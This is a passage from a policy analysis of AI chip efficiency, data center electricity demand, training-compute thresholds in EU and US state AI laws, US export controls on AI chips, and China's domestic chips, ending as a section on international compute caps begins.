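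But both would have to pay for the extra computing. The megawatt site has room for about 570 H100s, which cost about $17 million at $30,000 each. After the gain, it could power the equivalent of 57,000. If hardware still cost the same per operation, filling the site would take $1.7 billion, and filling the gigawatt site would take $1.7 trillion. A small laboratory with only $17 million to spend would get the same compute as before and a lower electricity bill.

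The largest companies, by contrast, may be short of power but not of money. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, capital spending by the largest technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025 and was expected to rise by another 75% in 2026. With more efficient chips, a company limited only by power could install more of them at the same site. A gain in performance per watt alone could therefore widen the gap in compute between large and small developers. The ratio of their compute stays the same only if both can afford to fill their sites, or if the new chips do 100 times the work for the same price and power.

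Sources disagree about how often power is the real limit. Epoch AI called it a key constraint when it introduced its data on large sites. Ostrovsky argues that companies able to pay for chips can usually pay for electricity too, and points out that xAI brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days by installing gas turbines. The International Energy Agency (IEA) describes slow grid connections and shortages of turbines and high-bandwidth memory, and expects the memory shortage to last at least through 2027. More efficient chips would ease the shortages of electricity and turbines, but not the shortage of memory.

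Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year, while its power capacity has doubled every ten months, or 2.3-fold a year. These rates imply that computing per watt has risen 43% a year, close to the historical trend for chips. Efficiency has therefore added to the growth of these sites without reducing the power they use.

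In November 2026 the largest AI data center was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with a capacity of 1.5 million H100 equivalents, up from a record of 100,000 in September 2024. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion site will reach 3.7 million by January 2028. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. At fivefold annual growth, frontier training compute rises about 25-fold in that time.

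The same growth would quickly use up a sudden 100-fold gain in efficiency:

ln 100 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 2.9 years

Once training compute had also grown 100-fold, a frontier training run would need as much energy as it did before the efficiency gain. If the gain arrived gradually over ten years while compute kept growing fivefold a year, the energy for a run would rise almost 100,000-fold. That is impossible, so growth in compute will have to slow well before then, even with the efficiency gain. Ostrovsky estimates that a frontier run could need 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than the 7 gigawatts of the largest US power plant, although a company could spread the work over several sites.

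### The rebound effect and electricity demand

When greater efficiency leads people to use a technology more, some of the expected energy saving disappears. Economists call this the rebound effect. If AI chips became 100 times more efficient, people would have to do 100 times as much computing for total electricity use to stay the same.

Lower electricity bills alone could not cause such an increase. When energy is 10% of the cost, the 100-fold gain makes computing 9.9% cheaper. For a price cut that small to raise demand 100-fold, each 1% fall in price would have to raise demand by about 56%, which is not plausible. A full rebound is more likely where developers are short of power, because they would use all the power their grid connection could supply. It could also occur if the new chips cost much less per operation.

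The recent record looks like a large rebound. The IEA estimates that the energy used for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025. If all their electricity went to such tasks, they did at least 15 times as much work as the year before. The major providers reported three times as many users, so each user would account for at least five times as much work. People have moved to more demanding tasks, which explains part of the increase. According to the IEA, making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as generating a simple text answer.

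These figures do not show how much of the growth came from better efficiency. Models also became more capable and investors spent heavily, so demand would probably have risen quickly even if the energy per task had stayed the same. Measuring the rebound would require comparing actual use with what use would have been without the efficiency gains, which nobody can observe.

DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025. According to CSIS's *The AI Power Surge*, it performed close to the best models with much less computing, and some people concluded that huge data centers might no longer limit progress in AI. Electricity use by AI-focused data centers still grew by half that year.

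Efficiency has held down electricity demand before. The Center on Global Energy Policy reports that US data centers' demand grew by 24% between 2005 and 2010, then stayed below 2% of national consumption through 2015, largely because computing and cooling improved. But Mytton notes in *AI data center energy in 2026* that the largest saving came from moving work from companies' inefficient server rooms to modern cloud facilities. The major AI laboratories already use such facilities, so they can't make that saving again.

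The IEA does not expect efficiency to stop the growth this time. Its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects that the world's data centers will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, double the current level (reported in Kitson 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). Earlier in the year, the agency projected 950 terawatt-hours for 2030 and estimated 2025 consumption at 485. It also expected AI-focused data centers to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030.

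Much of the new demand comes from a small number of projects. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) puts the planned capacity of 93 large AI sites at around 50 gigawatts, comparable to the demand of Great Britain. The IEA expects data centers' carbon emissions to rise by 70% by 2030. Their electricity use would rise faster, so each kilowatt-hour would produce about 15% less carbon. In the United States, natural gas would still supply around 60% of data centers' electricity.

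## Training-compute thresholds in European and US state law

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all use the number of operations in a training run to help decide which AI developers have special safety duties. More efficient chips make it cheaper to train a model that crosses a threshold, which can bring more developers under these laws. They don't push existing models over a threshold, because the number of operations used to train those models stays the same. Better algorithms may keep a developer below a threshold, because they achieve the same capability with fewer operations.

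### What the four laws require

The EU's AI Act has the lowest threshold, at 10^25 floating-point operations. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's text as of July 2026, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that has "high impact capabilities", and the Act classifies such models as posing systemic risk. The three state laws start at 10^26 operations and also count integer operations.

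| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | over 10^25 | over 10^26 | over 10^26 | over 10^26 |
| Yearly revenue at which full duties apply | no condition | over $500 million | over $500 million | over $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
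| Start | duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, some duties 2028 |

According to *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the Commission (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a developer whose model exceeds the EU threshold must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the market, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

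The state laws have two tiers. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must report critical safety incidents and publish a short report with each new model, including details such as its release date and intended uses. Only a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarize its risk assessments. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

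New York copied most of this. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and share the cost of the office that supervises them. The fines in the table apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but doesn't face them. Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

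The EU also has a much lower threshold, at which a model generally counts as general-purpose and its developer takes on lighter duties, such as documentation. The Commission's guidelines set it at 10^23 operations for models that generate language, images or video and can do a wide range of tasks, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The threshold is only indicative, so a model above it may not count as general-purpose, and one below it may.

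### The energy and cost of reaching a threshold

An H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak performs about 396 trillion operations per second, so the energy its chips use to reach the state threshold is:

10^26 FLOP ÷ 396 trillion FLOP/s ≈ 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 70 million chip-hours

70 million chip-hours × 0.7 kilowatts ≈ 49 GWh

The chips' 49 GWh is about as much electricity as 4,700 American homes use in a year. If the chips account for 40% of a facility's power, the whole site uses about 123 GWh. Making the chips 100 times as efficient would cut their use to 0.49 GWh, about what 47 homes use in a year.

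Nvidia's current Rubin chip is still far from that. The table gives the energy used by the chips alone, always at 40% of peak:

| Chip and number format | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 4.9 GWh | 49 GWh |
| H100, 8-bit | 2.5 GWh | 25 GWh |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 3.1–4.0 GWh | 31–40 GWh |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 0.7–0.9 GWh | 7–9 GWh |
| 100 times as efficient as the H100 at 16 bits | 0.05 GWh | 0.5 GWh |

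Most of the saving between the first row and the fourth comes from the shorter number format. None of the four legal definitions specifies a format, so an 8-bit floating-point operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. As developers move to 8-bit training, they will be able to reach the thresholds with much less electricity, even on the same chips.

At the late-2025 rental price of about $1.50 an hour, 70 million H100-hours cost $105 million. The site's electricity, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, makes up only about $10 million of that. A 100-fold gain in performance per watt alone would therefore bring few additional developers over the threshold. But if performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, the same run will cost a tenth as much after 5.8 years.

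The lower EU threshold, 10^23 operations, has become cheap to cross. A single server with eight H100s would reach it in a year running at 40% of peak performance. Renting the server for that long would cost about $105,000, which many university groups could afford.

In *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Orrick expects faster computing and continued investment to bring more models over California's compute threshold. Because of the revenue condition, a start-up that crosses this threshold takes on only the lighter duties. In the EU, the same start-up would owe the full set at a tenth of the compute, so wider access to compute extends the reach of European law more. Erben and colleagues cited aggressive projections of hundreds of models above 10^25 FLOP by 2026, but their own forecast was extremely uncertain, with a range of 25 to 2,007 across three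 dates between August 2025 and August 2026. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months.

### How quickly algorithms improve

The most widely used estimate of algorithmic progress comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and others, who fitted a statistical model to more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is equivalent to a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year.

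*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and others, disputes how widely that rate applies. The researchers removed individual innovations from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. These measurements, combined with estimates from other research, explained a gain of less than 100-fold between 2012 and 2023, whereas the earlier estimate implied 22,000-fold. Most of the difference came from improvements that help large models much more than small ones, mainly the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. With such improvements included, the researchers could account for a 6,930-fold gain, or about 2.2-fold a year.

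For a fixed threshold, the important question is how long it takes for a capability that now requires 10^26 operations to require only 10^25:

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Time for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Compute halves every 5 months | 5.3-fold | 1.4 years |
| Compute halves every 8 months | 2.8-fold | 2.2 years |
| 6,930-fold in 11 years | 2.2-fold | 2.9 years |
| Compute halves every 14 months | 1.8-fold | 3.9 years |
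| Under 100-fold in 11 years (small models) | under 1.5-fold | over 5.5 years |

Models near the thresholds are large, so the slowest rate probably doesn't apply to them. But the transformer was a one-time change, and another that large may not come soon. These estimates are also based on how well a model predicts text, and they largely leave out recent gains from reasoning training. Erben and colleagues add that experiments at the scale of the largest models are prohibitively expensive and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. A two- to threefold gain per year is a reasonable working figure for large models, but a regulator shouldn't rely on it for more than a year or two.

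DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek-R1 is built, shows how a strong model can stay below a threshold. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so its main training run took:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

R1 came close to the best models of its time, although its training compute was only a third of the EU threshold. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that California's fixed threshold will likewise miss future models that are as powerful as today's but need less training.

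### Compute as a first filter

In an earlier paper also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute is the best available measure for deciding which models need further scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can check it. They call it an imperfect proxy for risk and propose using it as an initial filter.

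A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, either from the planned model, as in the calculation for DeepSeek-V3, or from the hardware:

operations = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × share of peak achieved

Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates, because a large difference between them could reveal an error or a false report. The hardware method is accurate only if the formula uses the chip's peak speed for the number format used in training. If a developer trained at 8 bits but used the 16-bit peak, a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations would be estimated at 7.5 × 10^25, which is below the state threshold.

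Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so thresholds in their current form will probably fail to reduce risk. For example, Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a large model from 2023, a year later, although it was less than a twentieth of the size and its training run took about a fifth as many operations.

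This is good evidence that a given number of operations means different things in different years. It is weaker evidence against using compute to identify the leading models in any one year, when developers use similar methods and the largest runs usually produce the strongest models. Hooker also recommends thresholds that change over time, which is close to what supporters of compute thresholds propose. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects more broadly that a single number departs from the technology-neutral approach of the rest of the AI Act.

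Another problem is deciding which operations to count. In distillation, for example, suppose the teacher model uses 1 trillion parameters per token and writes 5 trillion tokens, which a model with 50 billion parameters then learns from:

- Writing the text: 2 × 1 trillion × 5 trillion = 10^25 FLOP
- Training the small model: 6 × 50 billion × 5 trillion = 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP

The two steps together exceed the EU threshold, but the small model's own training uses less than a sixth of that amount. The AI Act counts computation intended to improve a model before its release, and its recitals mention synthetic data. The state laws count the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but do not mention computation by a teacher model.

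New York's original law covered models distilled from a larger model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra, but the amended law has no such rule.

Reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, raise a similar question, since running them takes computation but doesn't directly change the parameters of the model in training. Erben and colleagues recommend counting by default all computation that contributes directly to updating a released model's parameters, with specific exclusions. They acknowledge that any definition gives developers a reason to design their training around it. Heim and Koessler had suggested counting only the large initial training run, because measuring again after every round of fine-tuning would be impractical. This is simpler, but it would now miss the reinforcement learning behind many recent gains in model capability.

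None of the four thresholds counts the operations a model performs when people use it. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 give better answers when they generate more text before replying, so a model below the threshold can become more capable without further training. More efficient chips make generating text cheaper. If it cost a hundredth as much, a user could have a model reason 100 times as long for the same money, though each increase would probably help less than the last.

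### Raising the line, testing models or regulating companies

A legislature that wants to keep a threshold current has to decide what it should track. Training compute at the frontier grows about fivefold a year, while the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about 2.8-fold. Starting from 10^26 operations, after three years the threshold would have to be:

- to stay level with the largest training runs: 10^26 × 5³ ≈ 1.3 × 10^28
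- to stay level with a fixed capability: 10^26 ÷ 2.8³ ≈ 4.6 × 10^24

The second threshold is more than 2,700 times lower than the first. It would cover many older and less capable models, and more developers would be able to cross it as hardware became cheaper.

Erben and colleagues prefer a threshold that keeps pace with the most advanced models. They recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models so that regulators have enough time to examine each one. They also consider setting the threshold automatically at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, but leading companies could then influence it by choosing when to disclose a run.

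Their approach makes the workload manageable, but it doesn't cover cheaper models that later acquire a dangerous capability. They would deal with such models through other rules and lower the threshold only as a last resort. California's legislators also recognized this problem in the findings that open SB 53, where they wrote that smaller companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

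Capability tests could fill part of this gap. The AI Act already allows the Commission to designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations if its capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. This is the best legal answer to cases like DeepSeek-V3, because it doesn't depend on how efficiently a developer trained the model. But capability tests require a finished model, while a compute threshold can alert a regulator before training begins, so the two work better together.

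Governments can also base duties on a company's size. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), propose regulating developers according to measures such as their spending on AI research and development. The state laws combine both approaches by applying their full duties only to companies with a model above 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in revenue.

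New York first set its threshold for a large developer at $100 million in total compute costs for training frontier models. It then switched to California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. At late-2025 rental prices, $100 million paid for about one training run of 10^26 operations. If computing became ten times cheaper, a developer could do about ten such runs before reaching the original threshold.

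The revenue and spending tests therefore both keep small developers out of the strictest rules as hardware improves, but neither covers a small company with a dangerous model. The revenue test also misses a start-up that raises billions of dollars from investors and trains a frontier model before it sells anything, which a spending test would cover. In the state laws, the revenue test doesn't extend the strictest rules to models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however rich the developer is.

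### Official reviews in 2025 and 2026

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the EU threshold when necessary, for reasons such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to cover a fixed level of capability, but more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the best-funded developers.

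France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption of high impact. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. In February 2026 it listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but by April it hadn't committed to a change. The EU amended other parts of the AI Act in July and left the 10^25 threshold in place.

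California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited public comments until June 1, 2026. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Both considerations favor keeping some measure of compute.

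Any change will still need a new law. According to the California State Assembly's *SB 53* analysis, legislators removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. They also raised the revenue condition from $100 million to $500 million. New York's supervisory office will publish yearly reports, including any recommended updates to the law, starting in 2028, and Illinois will follow in 2029. If the largest training runs grow fivefold each year, they will by then be roughly 5 to 30 times their present size.

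## US export controls on AI chips, and China's less efficient alternatives

US export controls apply to hardware, whereas training thresholds apply to a model regardless of how its developer got the hardware. The controls are mainly meant to limit how much computing power Chinese companies can obtain. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, defines the controlled chips by their speed and size and sets no limit on performance per watt.

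### How the rules define a controlled chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula, which counts a multiply-accumulate as two operations, as most data sheets do:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

The speed is the theoretical peak, excluding any gain from skipping zeros. If a chip supports several number formats, the exporter has to use the one with the highest TPP. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimeters. Without a density limit, a buyer could assemble a powerful system from many small chips that each stay below the TPP limit.

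A chip for data centers is controlled if it falls in any of these ranges:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Exporters of lower-tier chips may qualify for a license exception. The rule covers chips for other uses, such as gaming, only if their TPP is 4,800 or more. BIS also controls separately sold high-bandwidth memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. Chinese chipmakers need such memory for their own accelerators.

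Nvidia's H200 and L20 show how the calculation works. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* lists the H200 at 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The L20, which Nvidia designed for Chinese customers, performs 239 trillion at 8 bits. Their dies measure about 814 and 609 square millimeters:

- H200: 989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832 TPP, and 15,832 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4
- L20: 239 × 8 = 1,912 TPP, and 1,912 ÷ 609 ≈ 3.14

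The H200's TPP is more than three times the threshold for the upper tier. The L20 falls outside every range because its density is 2% below the minimum of 3.2.

A chip can also fall outside the ranges and still need a license. Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, but in April 2025 the US government told the company to apply for licenses, citing the chip's memory and link bandwidth. The H20 reads 4 trillion bytes per second from memory, more than the H100. TPP doesn't measure bandwidth, so it understates how useful such a chip is for inference.

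### From the first rule to remote access

The first version of the controls, issued in October 2022 (BIS, 2022), covered chips that scored at least 4,800 on a forerunner of TPP and could exchange at least 600 billion bytes per second with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept most of the arithmetic speed but had slower links. In October 2023, BIS (2023) dropped the condition on links and added performance density as a criterion. It also rewrote the formula, because exporters had complained that "operation" was undefined.

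BIS added the limit on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the parameters of some closed models. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

The largest loosening followed in December 2025, when President Trump said the United States would allow sales of the H200 to China in return for a 25% fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. BIS now reviews license applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies, with a TPP of 20,800.

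The exporter has to show that the sale will not make American customers wait longer for their chips, and an independent US laboratory has to test each shipment. The total TPP sent to China may not exceed half of what US customers have received of the same product. The exporter must also report the chip's peak power so BIS can calculate its performance per watt, but the agency doesn't say how it will use the figure.

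Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, restricts exports to data centers that supply these companies with large amounts of computing power. It also requires licenses for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for US-owned companies, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the limit at a combined TPP of 12 million per data center or group of linked data centers.

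That is about 758 H200s. Running at 40% of their 16-bit peak, they could repeat DeepSeek-V3's main training run in about four months. About 86 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, slightly more than one rack, reach the same total.

### How efficiency gains act on fixed limits

BIS conceded in 2023 that its fixed parameters might need to be re-evaluated over time. The limits for a single chip have not changed since, and Morrison Foerster lists no change to them in the November 2026 rule. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, has a TPP of 4,992, just over the upper limit, while the newer Rubin has about 140,000.

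Consumer products are also crossing the TPP limit of 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card has a TPP of about 6,700, so the company made a slower version for China with a TPP of about 4,750. A recent phone chip that performs 35 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 280. If phone chips improved by 40% a year at constant power, they would reach the limit in about eight and a half years. A 100-fold gain would take them to 28,000, which is also above the limit for case-by-case review.

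Shorter number formats have less effect on TPP than on speed, because the formula multiplies speed by the number of bits:

| Chip | TPP at 16 bits | TPP at 8 bits | TPP at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,800 | 15,800 | none |
| Blackwell Ultra | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |
| AMD MI455X | 80,500 | 161,000 | 161,000 |

Rubin performs almost nine times as many operations per second at 4 bits as at 16, but its TPP is only 2.2 times as high. Weighting by bit length keeps exporters from crossing a limit just because they added a shorter format, but it also allows more operations per second under the limit as formats shrink. A chip with a TPP just below 2,400 can perform 150 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 4 bits, so if a model runs well at 4 bits, a Chinese buyer gets four times as many operations from a chip with the same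 rating.

A gain in performance per watt can change a chip's legal status, depending on how the designer uses it. Suppose Nvidia made the H20 100 times as efficient. It could cut the power from 400 watts to 4 at the same speed, leaving the TPP and density unchanged. If it kept the power at 400 watts instead, the TPP would rise to about 237,000, far above every limit. The rules would therefore let China have the 4-watt version, which would be much cheaper to run, but a buyer would still need about 59 of them to match the TPP of one Rubin GPU.

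BIS presumes that an advanced chip is controlled unless the designer or the factory that makes it shows otherwise. Under the 2025 text, one way to do so is to attest that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, that limit is scheduled to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The November 2026 rule narrowed the options that designers in some countries have for overcoming the presumption.

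### Huawei's systems and Nvidia's

The best public power estimate for a large Huawei system is for the CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of the company's Ascend 910C accelerators. SemiAnalysis compared it with Nvidia's GB200 rack in April 2025:

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 300 quadrillion | 180 quadrillion |
| Power | 559 kilowatts | 145 kilowatts |
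| Operations per joule | 0.54 trillion | 1.24 trillion |

Huawei's system is faster because it has more than five times as many chips, but it uses 2.3 times as much energy per operation. The efficiency gap is larger when the comparison is with newer hardware that uses shorter number formats. The shortest format the 910C supports is 8-bit integers, with which Huawei's system would perform about 1.1 trillion operations per joule. Nvidia's planned Rubin site would perform about 14 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, or 13 times as many, even with the energy for cooling included.

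The gap may be smaller for inference. SemiAnalysis found that the CloudMatrix used 1.8 times as much power as the GB200 rack per unit of memory bandwidth. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Chinese chips needed 30% to 50% more electricity per token than the H20, whose memory bandwidth Nvidia kept high when it reduced the chip's arithmetic speed. Huawei's next series, the Ascend 950, adds 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats. Huawei's September 2025 roadmap gives the chips' speed and bandwidth but not their power consumption.

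The extra electricity costs little compared with the hardware. To match one CloudMatrix at 16 bits, GB200 racks would draw about 242 kilowatts, so the Huawei system uses 317 kilowatts more. The Financial Times put the price of power for data centers in some inland provinces at about 0.4 yuan, or 5.6 US cents, per kilowatt-hour:

317 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × $0.056 ≈ $156,000 a year

Huawei's CloudMatrix system reportedly sells for about $8 million, so the extra electricity it uses because of its lower efficiency costs around 2% of the purchase price each year, excluding cooling. For a training run of 10^26 operations at 40% of peak performance, Huawei's systems would use 129 GWh and Nvidia's would use 56 GWh. The extra electricity would cost about $4 million. Finishing the run in 90 days would take 107 CloudMatrix systems, which would cost more than $850 million in total.

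### Whether cheap power makes up for inefficient chips

China can supply this electricity. Chinese companies would need about 69 gigawatts to match the 30 gigawatts of AI data centers that the world had at the end of 2025, using hardware that needs 2.3 times as much energy. China added about 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024. Most of that was solar and wind, which on average produce far less than their rated output, but even at a fifth of the rating the additions would supply 86 gigawatts.

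Supplying the chips is much harder. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. At the CloudMatrix's power per chip, 200,000 chips would draw about 290 megawatts and have the 16-bit computing performance of roughly 158,000 H100s. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Even that many would draw less than one gigawatt.

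Chip output is the constraint on Chinese AI, a conclusion SemiAnalysis also reached. Cheap electricity helps companies run inefficient chips but doesn't help them obtain the chips. Huawei's factories cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and US controls restrict the company's supply of high-bandwidth memory.

China's handling of the H200 complicates this argument, because its government has turned away chips that its companies want. In July 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported Kessler's statement that very few had arrived. The first deliveries under Chinese import licenses followed in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Several large internet companies then obtained about 10,000 H200s each.

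By November, around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to the Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If that number is right, they had nearly four times the 16-bit computing power of the 200,000 Huawei chips in Kessler's estimate. But Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter that ended in October, which would pay for about 80,000 H200s at $30,000 each, so most of the stock may be unsold, or the 600,000 figure may be too high. Nvidia has since stopped shipping these chips to China, without explaining why.

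China's leaders seem willing to accept a shortage of computing power now so that domestic chipmakers have customers. The shortage is therefore partly their choice, but it would be far smaller if Huawei could make as many chips as Nvidia.

### China's efficiency rules for data centers

China also regulates the efficiency of its data centers, mainly through power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the power a whole site uses divided by the power that reaches the computers. A national plan from July 2024 set a maximum PUE of 1.25 for new large data centers. PUE accounts for cooling and power conversion but not for the efficiency of the chips, so a site full of CloudMatrix systems could meet the limit while using 2.3 times as much energy per operation as a site full of GB200 racks.

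In March 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had also advised operators to choose chips that meet an efficiency standard, which Nvidia's H20 did not meet. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 400 watts, or 0.37 trillion per joule, about a quarter of the H100's efficiency. Nvidia made it from the same silicon as the H100 but cut its arithmetic speed to stay below the US limit, which left it too inefficient for the Chinese standard.

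Nvidia had about $17 billion in sales to China in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, so strict enforcement of the Chinese standard could have cost it a great deal. According to the newspaper, officials had discouraged large companies from buying the H20 but had not enforced the standard strictly. Within weeks, the US license requirement stopped H20 shipments, so it is impossible to tell how many sales the standard would have prevented.

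Later that year, according to the Financial Times, local governments began cutting power bills by up to half for large data centers that used domestic chips, after companies complained about the chips' running costs. Officials had discouraged the use of an American chip as too inefficient, and were now subsidizing electricity for Chinese chips that used more energy per token. A preference for domestic suppliers explains both policies better than a concern for saving energy does.

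### Whether a 100-fold gain would widen the gap

The effect of a 100-fold gain on China's position depends on who could manufacture it. Suppose that factories such as TSMC's deliver the full gain and Chinese factories can copy only the part that comes from better design. Starting from today's 2.3-fold gap in energy per operation:

| Source of the 100-fold gain | Gain in China | Gap afterward |
|---|---|---|
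| Advanced manufacturing only | none | 230-fold |
| 10-fold manufacturing, 10-fold design | 10-fold | 23-fold |
| 2-fold manufacturing, 50-fold design | 50-fold | 4.6-fold |
| Design only | 100-fold | 2.3-fold |

Even in the last row the gap doesn't close, because the leading factories can make the same designs. It would close only if the new chips worked equally well when made with older manufacturing processes, as some analog designs might.

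The first row is unlikely, because the industry's roadmap includes only about a twofold further improvement in transistors. But high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging would probably have to provide much of a 100-fold gain, and China lags in both, so the gap seems more likely to widen somewhat than to close. If the leading factories also used the gain to make each chip faster, China would need many more chips to keep up, and it already has too few.

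China has many older factories, so a design that suited them would help it more by increasing its supply of chips than by saving electricity. US limits might also be poorly suited to these chips. In its density formula, BIS counts only the area of dies with non-planar transistors, such as FinFETs. A chip made entirely with older, planar transistors has no area to count, so it would seem to come under the rule only if its TPP reached 4,800.

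## Proposed international limits that depend on finding and counting chips

Export controls limit one country's supply of chips but don't limit how much AI training the exporting country can do. Some researchers want agreements that would bind every country, including the United States. Such an agreement can work only if governments can check how many chips other countries have and how those chips are used. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed an early version, which would ban AI systems developed with more than an agreed amount of compute.

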